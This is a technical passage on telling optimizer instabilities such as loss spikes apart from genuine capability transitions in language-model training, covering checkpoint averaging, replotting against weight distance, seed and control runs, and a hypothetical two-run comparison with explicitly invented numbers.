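*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages recent checkpoints to make benchmark results steadier. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging divides its variance by N. In one language model, averaging four checkpoints raised the rank correlation between training progress and score from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test and from 0.07 to 0.39 on a mathematics test. The correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on a test of general knowledge.

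The spacing matters because noise in different checkpoints may be correlated. For a direction with curvature λ, the formula in *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives a correlation of (1 − ηλ)^T between checkpoints T steps apart. At the edge of stability, 1 − ηλ is close to −1, so the correlation changes sign with each additional step. Checkpoints 100 steps apart, an even number, can therefore lie on the same side of the valley, and averaging them leaves the oscillation in place. Averaging consecutive steps cancels most of it.

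An averaging window that is too long can hide a real transition. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that it can mix models that compute different things and blur useful progress. Averaging models also has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate at the end of training, so a fair comparison uses averaged models before and after the event.

### Replot against distance travelled

A gradual change can look abrupt if the optimizer suddenly takes longer steps. If the steps become ten times longer, a change that would have taken 10,000 steps takes only 1,000. Plotting the change against the distance the weights have moved, rather than the number of steps, makes it look gradual again.

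Chen and colleagues made this check for BERT's acquisition of syntax. The learning rate was an unlikely cause, since its warmup had ended at step 10,000 and it was falling smoothly when the loss dropped after step 20,000. They replotted the transitions against the size of the weights, their distance from initialization and the approximate length of their path, and the breaks remained on all three scales.

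The path length was estimated from saved checkpoints, so it leaves out movement between them. If weights jump back and forth by 1 unit and drift forward by 0.01 per step, they travel about 100 units in 100 steps but end only 1 unit from where they started. Leaving out the oscillation helps here, but the estimate can also miss a spike that starts and ends between checkpoints.

A change that spreads out on the new scale was fast because the steps were longer, but it may still involve a new ability. Even a change that stays abrupt is not necessarily unavoidable. Chen and colleagues note that such breakthroughs might vanish with a different architecture or optimizer settings.

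### Repeat with other seeds and a control

Loss spikes tend to occur at different steps when the random seed changes. When Tian and Paquette trained language models on the same data in the same order but with different initial weights, ordinary fluctuations in the loss appeared at the same steps across runs, but spikes did not. A test for transitions should therefore change the data order as well as the initial weights, because a feature that recurs at the same step may only reflect a particular batch.

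*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language-model runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed, while loss spikes appeared in only two runs. The evaluations nearest that point were at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, so they could miss timing differences of several hundred steps.

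Consistent timing across seeds is good evidence for a transition, but real transitions can also vary in timing. In Manir and Rupa's grokking runs, the delay before generalization varied roughly tenfold among the seeds that generalized. When timing varies, a control run that never makes the transition is more useful. If the control spikes just as often under the same optimizer settings, the spikes are not specific to the transition.

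A control run can have a transition of its own. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, the loss still had an early break at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the model learned a competing strategy. When they varied the point at which they lifted the suppression, grammatical ability consistently appeared after syntactic attention did, which is stronger evidence of a link than similar timing in ordinary runs.

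### Two hypothetical runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Two language models train with Adam at η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, with batches large enough for the full-batch limit of 38,000 to apply. In both runs, the preconditioned sharpness reaches 45,600 at step 10,000. The loss jumps from 2.9 to 3.6 and recovers within 150 steps. "Accuracy" in the table means accuracy at continuing a repeated phrase.

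| Test | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized sharpness at the spike | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy before the spike and 2,000 steps later | 12%, 12% | 12%, 78% |
| Branch from step 8,000 with β₂ = 0.95 | No spike; accuracy stays at 12% | No spike; accuracy reaches 77% by step 10,400 |
| Branch from step 8,000 with η halved | No spike; accuracy stays at 12% | No spike; accuracy is 12% at step 11,000 and 78% at step 12,500 |
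| Accuracy before and after, with weights averaged over 20 consecutive steps | 12%, 12% | 12%, 78% |
| Change in accuracy plotted against distance | None | Still abrupt |
| Five other seeds | Two spike, at different steps; accuracy stays at 12% | Two spike, at different steps; accuracy rises in all five near step 10,000 |
| One-layer control, five seeds | Two spike; accuracy stays at 12% | Two spike; accuracy stays at 12% |

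Run A had an optimizer instability and no detectable transition, while run B had both an instability and a transition. The sharpness and the loss curve alone would not have distinguished the two runs. In run B, the model also learned to continue phrases in the branch with the lower β₂, which had no spike. It learned more slowly in that branch, so stopping the branch at step 11,000 would have wrongly suggested that the ability depended on the spike.

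If accuracy in run B had also stayed at 12% with β₂ = 0.95, the result would have been ambiguous. Another branch could keep β₂ at 0.999 and lower the learning rate only for the few hundred steps around the spike. If accuracy then rose without a spike, the lower β₂ would be the more likely reason that accuracy had stayed at 12% in run B.
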